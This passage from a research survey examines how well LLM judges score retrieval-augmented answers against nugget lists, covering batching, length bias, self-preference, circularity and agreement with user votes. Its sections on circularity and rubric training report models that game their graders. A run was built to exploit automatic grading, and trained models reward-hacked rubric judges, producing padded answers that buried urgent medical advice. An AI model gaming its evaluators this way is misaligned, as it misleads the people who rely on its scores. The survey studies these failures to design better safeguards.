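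Other experiments favour judging each criterion in a separate call. *RubricEval* (2026) reports that judges were more accurate with one criterion per call than with a full checklist, and suggests that a judge is more likely to overlook an item in a long list. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell in seven of eight settings when the judge graded all the criteria together. The smaller of their two judges, Qwen2.5 3B, also became more permissive. They took the correct labels from a majority vote of three stronger models, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with those models.

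RuVerBench comes closest to testing how many items can share a prompt. On research reports, putting several criteria in one call changed accuracy only slightly, and sometimes improved it. On coding records, all six judges lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. The size of these losses is uncertain because few criteria were unmet, but the fact that every judge lost accuracy is harder to dismiss. The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens, compared with 7,000 for the reports, and the evidence for one criterion could be scattered through dozens of steps. A 400-word TREC answer is far shorter than either, which suggests that grading several items together should reduce average accuracy very little there, at least with a capable judge.

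Average accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a judge grades the same 100 items in two different groupings and makes 20 mistakes each time. If 12 of the mistakes occur in both groupings, each grouping also has eight that the other doesn't, so 16 verdicts change while accuracy stays at 80%.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured the effect of batching on five small models. In one task, the models graded students' short answers as correct, partial or incorrect, with 25 answers in each prompt. Regrouping the answers at random changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about whether an answer was correct, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items or rewording the instructions, changed 4% to 8%. The batched grades separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as grades given to each answer alone. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters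 were steadier, but 6% to 15% of their decisions still changed across this task and a second one on harmful comments.

In one case, the reference answer was that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance, and a student had written almost exactly that. One model marked the student's answer correct when grading it alone and in one batch, but only partially correct in two other batches. Its confidence was high each time.

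Xie and Alanwar also tested why verdicts change when items are grouped into different batches. A model writes its verdicts one after another, so it has the first eleven in context when it writes the twelfth. When they replaced the earlier verdicts with ones from another batch, 7% to 23% of the later verdicts changed. Replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. Shuffling each batch nine times and taking a majority vote removed less than half of the changes between groupings, partly because shuffling doesn't alter which items share the prompt.

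These batches contained different students' answers, whereas a nugget prompt contains one answer and several facts to look for. The effect could be weaker with nuggets because the judge grades only one answer, or stronger because the facts are related. For example, a judge that has just credited the answer with saying that African rulers' involvement was crucial to the slave trade may be more likely to credit it with saying that their cooperation enabled the trade.

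None of these experiments varied the number of nuggets per prompt while using the three TREC labels, so AutoNuggetizer's limit of ten is a convenient choice with little evidence for or against it. Researchers could test it directly against the roughly 35,000 human labels from 2024 by having GPT-4o label the same nuggets one, five and ten at a time. They should measure agreement with the assessors and also count how many labels change when the same nuggets are grouped differently, since those changes matter to anyone trying to diagnose a single answer.

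### Longer answers with the same facts

Longer answers often score higher, and for nugget scores they usually should, since they have room for more of the expected facts. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work arguing that longer answers win overall comparisons mainly because they contain more information. The correlation between length and score in ResearchRubrics therefore can't establish a bias toward length.

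Answer length biases a grade when extra words change it without adding anything the grade is meant to reward. Extra text could raise a nugget judge's score by including more phrases that loosely resemble a nugget, which the judge could wrongly label as support. It could also lower the score by making a stated fact easier to overlook.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) isolated the effect of length by pairing each of 50 answers with a longer version that elaborated on the original without adding new facts. Judges then chose between the two versions. On a scale where 0 means no preference and positive numbers favour the longer version, the judges labelled Llama, Pro and Flash scored +0.44, +0.40 and +0.24. Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter version. In a companion test with answers that had been cut short, all four judges, including the three that preferred longer versions,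 usually recognised the complete answer, with success rates from 88% to 100%.

*AudioJudge* (2025) reports similar evidence for models that judge spoken replies. When people had rated two replies as equally good, every model tended to prefer the longer one. But equally good replies may contain different information, so this comparison controls for content less tightly. The preference had little effect on the ranking of systems, because only about a fifth of the pairs were ties and it didn't favour particular systems.

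Both experiments asked which of two answers was better. That question invites a length bias, because a judge with no other reason to choose may pick the answer that looks more thorough. A nugget judge decides only whether a text states a given fact, so padding is less likely to sway it. The same design would work for nuggets, with the judge labelling the same list against both versions of each answer. People would have to check the longer versions carefully, because elaboration can make an implied fact explicit. If the original mentions "guns" and the expansion says "firearms", a judge that changes its label from partial support to support may be reacting to the clearer wording rather than to the added length.

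### Length bias with a rubric, and grading without one

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides the main evidence that a rubric protects against length bias. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote six sets of answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded every set three times, with the official answer and marking criteria where the examiners had published them. As checks, Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. The official answers averaged 99% of full marks, and the blank sheet got zero in all 432 gradings, so these judges were not inferring marks from the rubric alone.

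Lin concludes that the judges rewarded completeness, which tends to make an answer longer, rather than length itself. On the typical question, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score was between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the judge. But Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, while their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 for Sonnet and 0.868 for Luna. At high reasoning effort, Luna outscored Sonnet by 0.055 with answers less than half as long.

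That interpretation is reasonable, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two sets of answers differed in both writer and length. If Sonnet's longer answers were slightly worse and the judges slightly favoured length, the two effects could cancel. No human graded the answers, so nobody knows which set was better.

Equal averages are also compatible with higher scores for longer answers on most questions. Suppose Sonnet's answers scored 0.04 higher on 18 of the 24 questions and 0.09 lower on the other six:

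- average difference = (18 × 0.04 − 6 × 0.09) / 24 = 0.0075

That is almost exactly the gap Lin observed, but in this invented case the longer answer wins three times out of four. Those wins could reflect better answers or a small length bias, and we can only find out which by running an experiment with fixed content. Lin's result makes a large bias unlikely for these judges on fairly short answers, but it is weaker evidence about reports of several thousand words.

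Lin also removed parts of the rubric, using 12 of the questions and the same answers and judges. The first version dropped the marking criteria but kept the official answer. The second dropped both, leaving the judge with only the question and the response. A reliability of 1 would mean that the judges were interchangeable:

| | Full rubric | Official answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.628 |
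| Rise in average score | | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| Spread between writers, relative to the full rubric | 100% | 114% | 68% |

The marking criteria added almost nothing once the judge had the official answer. Without that answer, the judges gave higher scores, agreed less and distinguished less clearly between the writers. Their reasoning effort, which had made no difference to the scores before, began to affect them. The spread between the writers' scores largely persisted on a mathematics question that the judges could solve themselves, but fell to about a third of its size on questions where they needed the official answer to check the response. The spread figures are medians over five questions, because the writers' scores on the others were too close together to compare.

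This is encouraging for nugget scoring, since a nugget list is an official answer divided into pieces. It is less encouraging for methods such as RUBRIC, in which Farzi and Dietz give the judge questions without accepted answers. A strong judge may know enough about common topics to grade without accepted answers, but a long answer about a recent or obscure event is more like the examination questions on which the judges did badly.

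Lin did not repeat the length comparison without the rubric. The rubric may have prevented a length bias, or these judges may not have one even without it. Grading padded and unpadded versions of the same answers, with and without the official answer, would show which explanation is right.

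## Judges that share a model or method with the system they grade

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to be too generous to answers from its own model. It raises some systems' scores and not others', whereas a preference for long answers or for the first option in a list can affect every system in much the same way. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them.

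### Counting undeserved credit

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, got around this by looking only at criteria that an answer fails. They calculated how often a judge wrongly marks such criteria as satisfied, and compared the judge's rate for its own answers with its rate for other families' answers:

- self-preference ratio = false-credit rate on own answers / average false-credit rate on answers from unrelated models

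If a judge wrongly credits 15 of 100 failed criteria in its own answers and 10 of 100 in other models' answers, the ratio of the two error rates is 1.5. A judge that wrongly credits 15 of 100 in both cases is lenient, but its ratio is 1.

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families write answers and grade them, with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. On two of the three datasets, a program could check which criteria an answer failed. These were IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test. No program can check the criteria in the third dataset, HealthBench, so the reference there was a majority vote of five models.

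The table gives the ratio for the largest or strongest judges:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

The evidence is strongest on LiveCodeBench, where eight of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1. On IFEval, 11 judges had ratios above 1, but only two significantly, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 had a plausible range of 0.48 to 2.53. On HealthBench, six judges favoured their own answers, and five scored their own answers more harshly than other models'.

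GPT-5's ratio of 20 makes its bias seem larger than it is. GPT-5 judged about 97% of the LiveCodeBench criteria correctly, so the ratio compares two small error rates. A judge that wrongly passes 0.2% of other models' failures and 4% of its own would also have a ratio of 20. The mistakes in a strong model's code may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15, still very high. GPT-OSS's ratio fell to 1.13 among the hardest answers, so difficulty may explain much of its bias there.

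A judge can also give undeserved credit without favouritism. A model that misreads a programming problem when writing code may misread it the same way when grading, and so accept the wrong code.

On final HealthBench scores, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.6 points out of 100, after adjusting for how lenient or strict it was in general. The small Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate judge on this dataset, overrated itself by almost 11 points. Five of the 12 judges slightly underrated themselves. GPT-5's bias wouldn't have changed which model ranked first, because GPT-5 led the next model by eight points on the reference grades, but leading models are often much closer.

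Self-preference was stronger for criteria that deduct points and for criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals. It was weaker for criteria about accuracy or following instructions. This is mildly reassuring for nugget-based scoring, because nuggets are about facts and usually only add points.

### How far panels help

A majority vote of five judges, one from each family, reduced the bias. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's answers fell from 20.15 to 4.18 and the ratio for Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the reductions there was statistically significant.

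GPT-5 has only one vote in five, so at least two judges from other families must have made the same mistake each time the panel gave its code undeserved credit. The remaining 4.18 therefore can't come from GPT-5's self-preference alone. This is consistent with some of GPT-5's failures being hard for all the judges to spot. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges from different families tended to wrongly credit the same criteria. Majority voting can't correct an error that most of the panel makes.

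In a comparison of nearly 2,500 possible panels, the accuracy of the members mattered much more than the number of model families. Adding a weak judge for variety may therefore do little good. Dropping the criteria on which judges disagree also reduced self-preference, but those may be the hardest criteria, and a test without them could be less informative.

### Why one study found no family bias

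Newer models still show self-preference in some tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

Lin's study of examination answers found no sign that judges favor answers from their own model. Judges using GPT-5.6 Luna gave Luna's answers 0.874 of full marks and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Judges using Sonnet gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. Both groups scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, but the gap was smaller with the Sonnet judges, whereas self-preference would have made it larger. Lin notes that this doesn't rule out the bias in general, because the study had only one model from each family.

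Claude Sonnet 5 was a judge in both studies, so fairer models alone don't explain the difference. The tasks are a better explanation. Lin's judges mostly compared an answer with an official one. Ansari and colleagues gave their judges a rubric, but it covered general qualities such as accuracy, usefulness and completeness and contained no correct answers. Their judges had to decide for themselves what a good answer was, and a model is likely to have written its own answer to fit the same idea. The bias persisted in a smaller test without the rubric.

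The results from Pombal and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well. The bias was small on IFEval, where the criterion specifies exactly what to look for, and much larger on LiveCodeBench, where the judge must predict what the code will do. A criterion can be objective and still hard to check. Matching a nugget to an answer is closer to the IFEval task, so a nugget judge should have less self-preference than a judge that ranks whole answers.

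But Lin's averages could also hide a bias. The answers earned about 87% of the marks, which left little room for undeserved credit. Suppose an answer truly fails 15% of its criteria:

- Judge that wrongly credits 10% of failures: score = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.865
- Judge that wrongly credits 15% of failures: score = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.8725

The second judge gives 50% more undeserved credit, but the score rises by less than 0.01, about the size of the gaps in Lin's data. Lin has published the grades, including those given without the official answers. Checking them for family bias would be an easy way to test whether an official answer prevents it.

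### Circularity

Self-preference is one way a grade can stop being independent. Circularity is broader and can occur even when the judge does not favour its own writing. Suppose a developer and a test organiser both ask the same model what an answer should contain, and the model omits an important fact. The system's answer and the nugget list then both lack that fact, so the answer gets full marks.

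The measurement problem is that a rise in the judge's score no longer has one meaning. In this invented example, a developer adds part of the grading method to a system and the judge's score rises by 0.10:

| | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| After, if the answers improved | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| After, if only the score improved | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| After, if both happened | 0.54 | 0.62 |

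Nobody can tell from the last column which of these has happened.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, studied the problem in relevance grading, where the grader decides how well a passage fits a question. They used 75 search runs from TREC 2024 and UMBRELA, the model-based grader that also selects passages for AutoNuggetizer. Tau between UMBRELA's ranking of the runs and the human ranking was 0.89. They then simulated every system using UMBRELA's judgments. Tau was 0.63 among the top 60 runs and 0.38 among the top ten.

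For comparison, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) cites an older TREC experiment in which two independent sets of human labels produced rankings with a tau of about 0.90. So UMBRELA did nearly as well as a second set of human labels before the change, and much worse after it.

The headline figures somewhat overstate the drop. The 0.89 includes 15 weak runs that were easy to rank, and without them tau was already 0.84. Clarke and Dietz give no earlier figure for the top ten, but agreement among the top 20 was weak from the start, and tau there fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. Only 27 questions had human labels.

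Part of the drop may instead occur because systems that share a final step produce more similar results, and any grader has trouble ranking systems that are nearly equal. The scores are better evidence of inflation than the drop is. Twelve of the simulated runs scored above 0.95 (1 is a perfect ranking) with UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

Nugget scores have the same weakness. *Insider Knowledge* reports that a system with inside knowledge of the evaluation can get nearly perfect scores.

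### When the system really is better

A system that shares ideas with its grader may still deserve a higher score. In the simulation, using UMBRELA's judgments consistently improved the results according to the human labels too. Clarke's team had also submitted two runs to TREC that used a model's relevance judgments. One improved on the organisers' baseline run, moving from ninth to fourth in the human ranking and from seventh to third in the automatic one. The other, which the team had designed to exploit the automatic grading, came fifth in the automatic ranking but 28th in the human one.

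There are good reasons to build a system around nuggets. *From Nuggets to Clusters* (Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi, 2026) describes a TREC 2025 entry that condenses passages into short pieces of evidence, and a version that also groups them by subtopic before writing the answer. People often plan reports this way. A rule against any method that resembles the grading would exclude sensible designs along with those whose scores are inflated.

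The best evidence of real improvement is a similar rise in human grades. The graders should compare answers from before and after the change without knowing which is which. The questions should be new, and people should write the nuggets without starting from a model's draft. It also helps to measure something the developer wasn't trying to improve, such as the number of false statements.

An unrelated judge is a cheaper substitute, but comparing scores once isn't enough, because the second judge may simply be stricter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore tracks the gap between two judges throughout a model's training. A constant gap of 0.10 from the start may only mean that one judge is stricter, but if the gap grows to 0.25, the model has probably learned something that only the training judge rewards.

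### Training a model on rubric scores

Inflation is a particular risk when a rubric score is the reward in training, which is how Ma and colleagues intended their nugget-labelling model to be used. Studies of the effects of such training mostly use general rubrics rather than nugget lists, but the scoring is similar.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. The judge was the weak GPT-4o mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS 120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

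At regular intervals, they identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, most of the new credit GPT-4o mini gave was undeserved, according to the panel. Its mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: accepting part of a criterion as the whole, inferring something the answer hadn't stated, and accepting a related point in place of the required one. Nugget judges face the same difficulties with compound and implied facts.

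Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS, didn't solve the whole problem. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it didn't. Without the rubric, it rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on items that reward an answer for including something. All the items in a plain nugget list are of this kind, so nugget recall alone is a risky training target even with an excellent judge.

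*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal for medical advice. Training on the sum of many criteria raised a small Qwen model's rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but the model's score on a separate set of criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained answers were four times as long and could leave urgent advice until late in the text. In one answer, the instruction to call emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters.

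The paper attributes the fall to summed scoring, which lets an answer make up for missing the crucial point by including several easy ones. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the fall, since shortening the answers by 42% left the physician-criteria score unchanged. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only when an answer met all those in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. The strict vital score has the same weakness as the sum, because an answer that misses the one fact a reader most needs loses no more than it would for missing any other vital nugget.

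An unrelated judge using the original rubric would not have detected this problem, because the harm appeared only when the criteria changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not the training judge, produced both sets of scores, so the rise in coverage wasn't just a result of using the training judge.

These studies used models for the regrading, so it remains unclear how far people would agree. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel members against human experts on individual criteria and found macro F1 scores of about 0.80, but that check doesn't cover the panel's overall preferences without a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that such preferences can be unreliable. On science questions, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 90%. Both judges favoured the untrained model on medical questions and the trained one on writing.

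### Which safeguards work

Keeping the nuggets secret prevents developers from fitting a system to the list, but a model may be able to guess much of what is on it. In *Too Many Questions*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B write nugget questions for three TREC 2025 tracks from the requests alone. On two of the tracks, grading with these questions ranked the systems close to the official order, and as few as five questions per topic were often enough to do this. The questions may still have differed from the hidden nuggets, since different lists can produce similar rankings. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the test topics may be too easy for modern models, or that the organisers used models to help develop them.

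The source of the nugget list matters as well as its secrecy. The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends nuggets as a safeguard against circularity, provided that AI didn't generate them. By that standard, the post-edited lists at TREC offer only partial protection, because editors who start from a model's draft may stay close to it. Secret, human-written nuggets that include facts a model wouldn't predict give the strongest protection but are also the most expensive.

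Using a different model as the judge is easier, and it should come from a different family than the system it grades. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 gave undeserved credit to GPT-OSS, which is from the same family, about 12 times as often as to unrelated models. However, switching families removes only the errors specific to the original judge's family and doesn't fix gaps in the nugget list.

Blinding the judge to the systems' names does little about self-preference, because the judge can still favour a familiar style or a familiar set of facts. Ansari and colleagues had hidden the names when they measured the bias of 1.22 places, and revealing them reduced it by 0.09.

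TREC Auto-Judge (2025), a project for testing LLM judges, also keeps the human grades secret until participants have submitted their judges' scores. Participants receive anonymous answers from other TREC tracks to score. The 2026 deadline was 14 October, and the comparison with human grades follows the TREC conference. Because the grades are secret, participants can't tune their judges to them, and models can't have memorised them during training. The project also tests judges on new systems each year, which matters because a judge that did well on last year's systems may do badly once developers adopt the judge's methods.

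*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from a pilot with 2025 data. It tested two simple judges, one using Llama and one using Qwen, that gave each answer a single relevance grade. On the RAG track, the better judge had a tau of 0.51 with the official strict vital ranking, compared with 0.26 for a program that used no language model. The Llama judge matched the official F1 ranking on RAGTIME better than the Qwen judge did (0.54 against 0.47), while Qwen was slightly ahead on the RAG track. Farzi and colleagues note that another Llama model had produced the official RAGTIME scores. The gap is small, but a test of judges can be circular if the reference grades come from a model.

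Auto-Judge tests whether a judge works on a given set of systems. Developers can still build that judge into their next system, so someone has to check the grades by hand from time to time.

Human spot checks are the most direct safeguard, provided that people grade without seeing the judge's label and the sample is large enough. For example, a judge might wrongly credit 10% of missing nuggets in most systems' answers and 15% in answers from its own model. A check of 50 missing nuggets from each group would find about five errors in the first and seven or eight in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting the difference in error rates at the 5% significance level requires nearly 700 missing nuggets from each group, and more if many come from the same topics.

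The TREC assessors' labels from 2024 already include roughly 20,000 cases in which an answer lacked a nugget, and GPT-4o labelled the same answers. If the teams recorded which model wrote each run, the organisers could compare how often GPT-4o wrongly credited missing nuggets in answers written by GPT-4o and in all the others, without any new grading.

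## Nugget scores and the answers readers prefer

Trained assessors and LLM judges at TREC check answers against a list of facts. People who ask a question and pick the better of two answers have no such list, so their choices are a more independent check on whether nugget scores measure something readers want.

The public website Search Arena collects such choices. People type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems that can search the web, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both bad". Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe more than 12,000 votes from seven weeks in spring 2025 in *Search Arena*. Only about a fifth of the questions were simple factual lookups.

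Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, applied AutoNuggetizer to an early release of about 7,000 comparisons. They kept the 5,103 in which the user asked only one question, because a vote on a longer conversation doesn't show which reply the user liked.

### Building a list for each question

These questions came without reference answers or nugget lists. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues downloaded the web pages that the two systems had found, cut them into ten-sentence chunks and picked the 50 closest to the question. GPT-4.1 wrote nuggets from the question, these chunks and the two answers. The researchers included the answers because about 5% of the comparisons had no web addresses, and about 16% of the addresses in the other comparisons returned almost no text. The average list had 12.5 nuggets. GPT-4.1 then labelled each nugget against both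 answers.

Drawing nuggets from the answers being scored changes what the score measures. Suppose one answer states eight relevant facts and the other states four, with two facts appearing in both. If all ten distinct facts become nuggets, the answers score 0.8 and 0.4, so the score is close to a count of facts. A false statement could also become a nugget, and the answer that made it would get credit for it.

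The researchers counted both vital and okay nuggets and gave credit for partial support, because they found TREC's strict vital score too strict for short lists. With three vital nuggets, for example, a strict score can take only four values.

They treated a difference of up to 0.07 between the two scores as a tie. On a list of 12 or 13 nuggets, one more fully supported fact adds about 0.08, which is enough to make an answer the winner. They chose 0.07 because it split the comparisons that users had called ties most evenly between wins for the first system, wins for the second system and ties. One answer therefore still wins on nugget score in roughly two thirds of those comparisons.

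### Reading the 54.7%

Users picked a winner in 3,475 comparisons. The table shows how often the nugget scores matched their choices, and how often GPT-4.1 did when asked directly which answer was better. The numbers of ties and the last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | Nugget scores | GPT-4.1 asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner, when users chose system A (1,714) | 938 (54.7%) | 1,137 (66.3%) |
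| Same winner, when users chose system B (1,761) | 924 (52.5%) | 1,161 (65.9%) |
| Opposite winner | 817 | 1,102 |
| Tie | 796 | 75 |
| Agreement, leaving out ties | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| Agreement, counting each tie as half | 65.0% | 67.2% |

In the other 1,628 comparisons, users voted for a tie (about 1,046) or "both bad" (about 582).

The 54.7% agreement between nugget scores and user preferences is clearly better than chance. Because a nugget comparison has three possible outcomes, the chance baseline is about 39% rather than 50%, which is how often a score would match the user if it tied equally often and otherwise picked at random. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call it "quite remarkable" that fact recall alone predicts preferences more than half the time.

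They also found that the distribution of score differences differed significantly depending on whether users chose system A, system B or a tie. With thousands of comparisons, even a modest effect is highly significant. Their test statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was at most 0.313, so even the best single cutoff on the score difference would identify the user's choice only about 66% of the time ((1 + 0.313) / 2 = 0.66).

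The direct judge agreed with users more often than the nugget scores did, but it also contradicted them more often. Both differences arise largely because the direct judge almost never called a tie. When ties are handled the same way for both methods, the two perform about equally well, and which one comes out ahead depends on whether ties are dropped or split. Unlike the direct judge, the nugget method shows which facts produced its verdict.

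Neither method is clearly worse than people at guessing a stranger's preference. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons, and the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could easily be nine points higher or lower.

Combining the two methods may help a little. In *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), experts, nearly all of them PhD students, chose between two answers to research questions. GPT-4.1 mini matched their choices 71% of the time when asked directly, and 74% when each answer also earned points for covering items on a rubric drawn largely from survey articles. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time, so most of the gap between the model's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other remained.

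### Question types, languages and "Potatoes"

To see where nugget scores and users chose opposite winners, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate every question on eight qualities, and sorted the questions by their highest rating:

| Question type | Questions | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 196 | 19% |
| Based on an assumption | 28 | 18% |
| Multi-faceted | 299 | 18% |
| Incomplete | 631 | 16% |
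| Subjective | 601 | 15% |
| Knowledge-intensive | 1,142 | 15% |
| Reasoning-intensive | 288 | 14% |
| Harmful | 92 | 9% |

By language, the rate was 20% for German, 17% for English, 16% for Chinese and Portuguese, 15% for Russian and 13% for French.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues conclude that opposite verdicts are more likely when a question is underspecified or has several valid readings. That is plausible, but the differences are small. If ambiguous questions had the same rate as knowledge-intensive ones, there would be about eight fewer opposite verdicts among the 196. The percentages also include comparisons that users called ties, which can't produce an opposite verdict. German had the smallest share of user ties, which could account for its high rate of opposite verdicts, although Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also suspect that AutoNuggetizer works less well in German.

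Nugget scores agreed with users' preferences most often on knowledge-intensive questions, at 58.8% when users chose system A and 55.7% when they chose system B. This fits the method's purpose, since facts matter most on these questions.

The only case described in detail is the one-word query "Potatoes". One answer covered history and nutrition, and the other covered varieties and cooking methods. The first had the higher nugget score, but the user chose the second. Both answers were relevant, but only the user knew what the query was for, and a better list of facts about potatoes wouldn't have revealed it.

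Another of their experiments suggests that the web pages contributed little. When GPT-4.1 wrote nuggets from the two answers alone, agreement was 54.8% and 52.4%, almost the same as before. They find this encouraging for cases where no sources are available. The votes therefore also provide no evidence that checking facts against sources improved the lists.

### Why readers choose the less complete answer

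The TREC evaluation of 2026 produced a clearer conflict. According to Irankhah and colleagues, its guidelines reward nugget coverage, citation support and success in side-by-side comparisons as three separate outcomes. Zendel and colleagues entered two runs in the side-by-side comparisons, owa-glm5 and sol-research-first. Assessors graded them in two batches with different topics and procedures:

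| | Batch 1, 17 topics | Batch 2, 25 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Compared reports as a whole | Wrote nuggets from documents, then compared |
| Preference rating, owa-glm5 | 1,213 | 1,049 |
| Preference rating, sol-research-first | 1,063 | 1,125 |
| Strict vital score, owa-glm5 | 0.853 | 0.550 |
| Strict vital score, sol-research-first | 0.892 | 0.684 |

The ratings come from wins and losses against other systems, much as in chess. In the first batch, assessors clearly preferred the run with lower coverage, which did better on 13 of the 17 topics. On a topic about school safety, owa-glm5 covered a quarter of the vital items but won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the other run covered three quarters and won six of 14.

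The order reversed in the second batch, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Writing nuggets first may have made assessors care more about coverage. But the gap in coverage was also much larger in that batch, which included the topic on which owa-glm5 had accidentally submitted a single sentence.

Style might explain the first result. Sentences in owa-glm5's reports averaged 22 words, compared with 35 in the other run's, and a standard readability formula rated its reports easier on every topic. If readability had driven the choice, the preference should have been strongest on the topics with the largest readability gap. Zendel and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two, but with 17 topics they could have missed one.

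The evidence that readers prefer shorter answers is also weak. The preferred run was shorter on 15 of the 17 topics, but the difference in length didn't predict the preference either. In Search Arena, users tended to favour longer answers, though less so for factual lookups.

Readers' trust in citations can create a more serious gap between preference and quality. Miroyan and colleagues had a model check whether cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations, then estimated how the citations related to users' votes. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These are correlations, but they suggest that many users reward the presence of citations without opening them.

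The nugget list can also cause scores to differ from readers' preferences. Two good answers that contain everything on the list get the same score, even if one has a further detail that makes it much more useful. A generated list tends to contain the obvious facts, which strong systems rarely miss.

### Nuggets from winning and losing answers

In *Too Many Questions*, Dietz and colleagues try to fix this with PrefNugget, a method that looks for facts on which better and worse answers differ:

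1. GPT-OSS 120B compares each system's answer with four others and picks the better one each time.
2. The program ranks the answers by wins minus losses and starts with the pairs at the top.
3. For each pair, the model writes at most one new question that the winner answers much better than the loser. It stops at 20 questions or after 100 pairs.
4. The model grades every answer from 0 to 5 on each question. An answer's score is its highest or its average grade.

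They compared the resulting system rankings with NIST's official ones for three TREC 2025 tracks. PrefNugget came closest on DRAGUN, where systems provide background that helps readers judge a news article, and on sub-narrative coverage in the RAG track. Pooling PrefNugget's questions with those from other methods worked better for the strict vital score. All the methods did well on RAGTIME's nugget coverage. Starting from strong answers consistently beat starting from random ones, which supports the idea that differences between good answers are informative.

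PrefNugget did less well in a second test. Dietz and Yang, in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, report a tau of 0.39 between its best version and the official ranking, compared with 0.22 for a simple length baseline. The official score also rewarded accurate citations, which PrefNugget doesn't check. Dietz and Yang also used the questions to write reports. Their best reports, with an F1 score of 0.59, copied word for word the passages that answered PrefNugget's questions. When the model put the answers in its own words, reports based on questions from its own knowledge scored higher (0.52) than those based on PrefNugget's (0.48).

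In PrefNugget, a language model picks the winning answers, and the method uses no reader preferences, despite its name. The tests measure agreement with assessors' scores for coverage and citations, so they don't show that PrefNugget predicts readers' choices any better than an ordinary nugget list does.

Readers don't necessarily need the facts that distinguish one answer from another. For a report on the rising demand for avocados, two of the first five questions were how many litres of water a Moroccan avocado takes and by what percentage Mexico's suitable growing areas could shrink by 2050. A reader could be satisfied without either figure. A fact that every strong answer contains doesn't distinguish between them, so it may never appear on the list.

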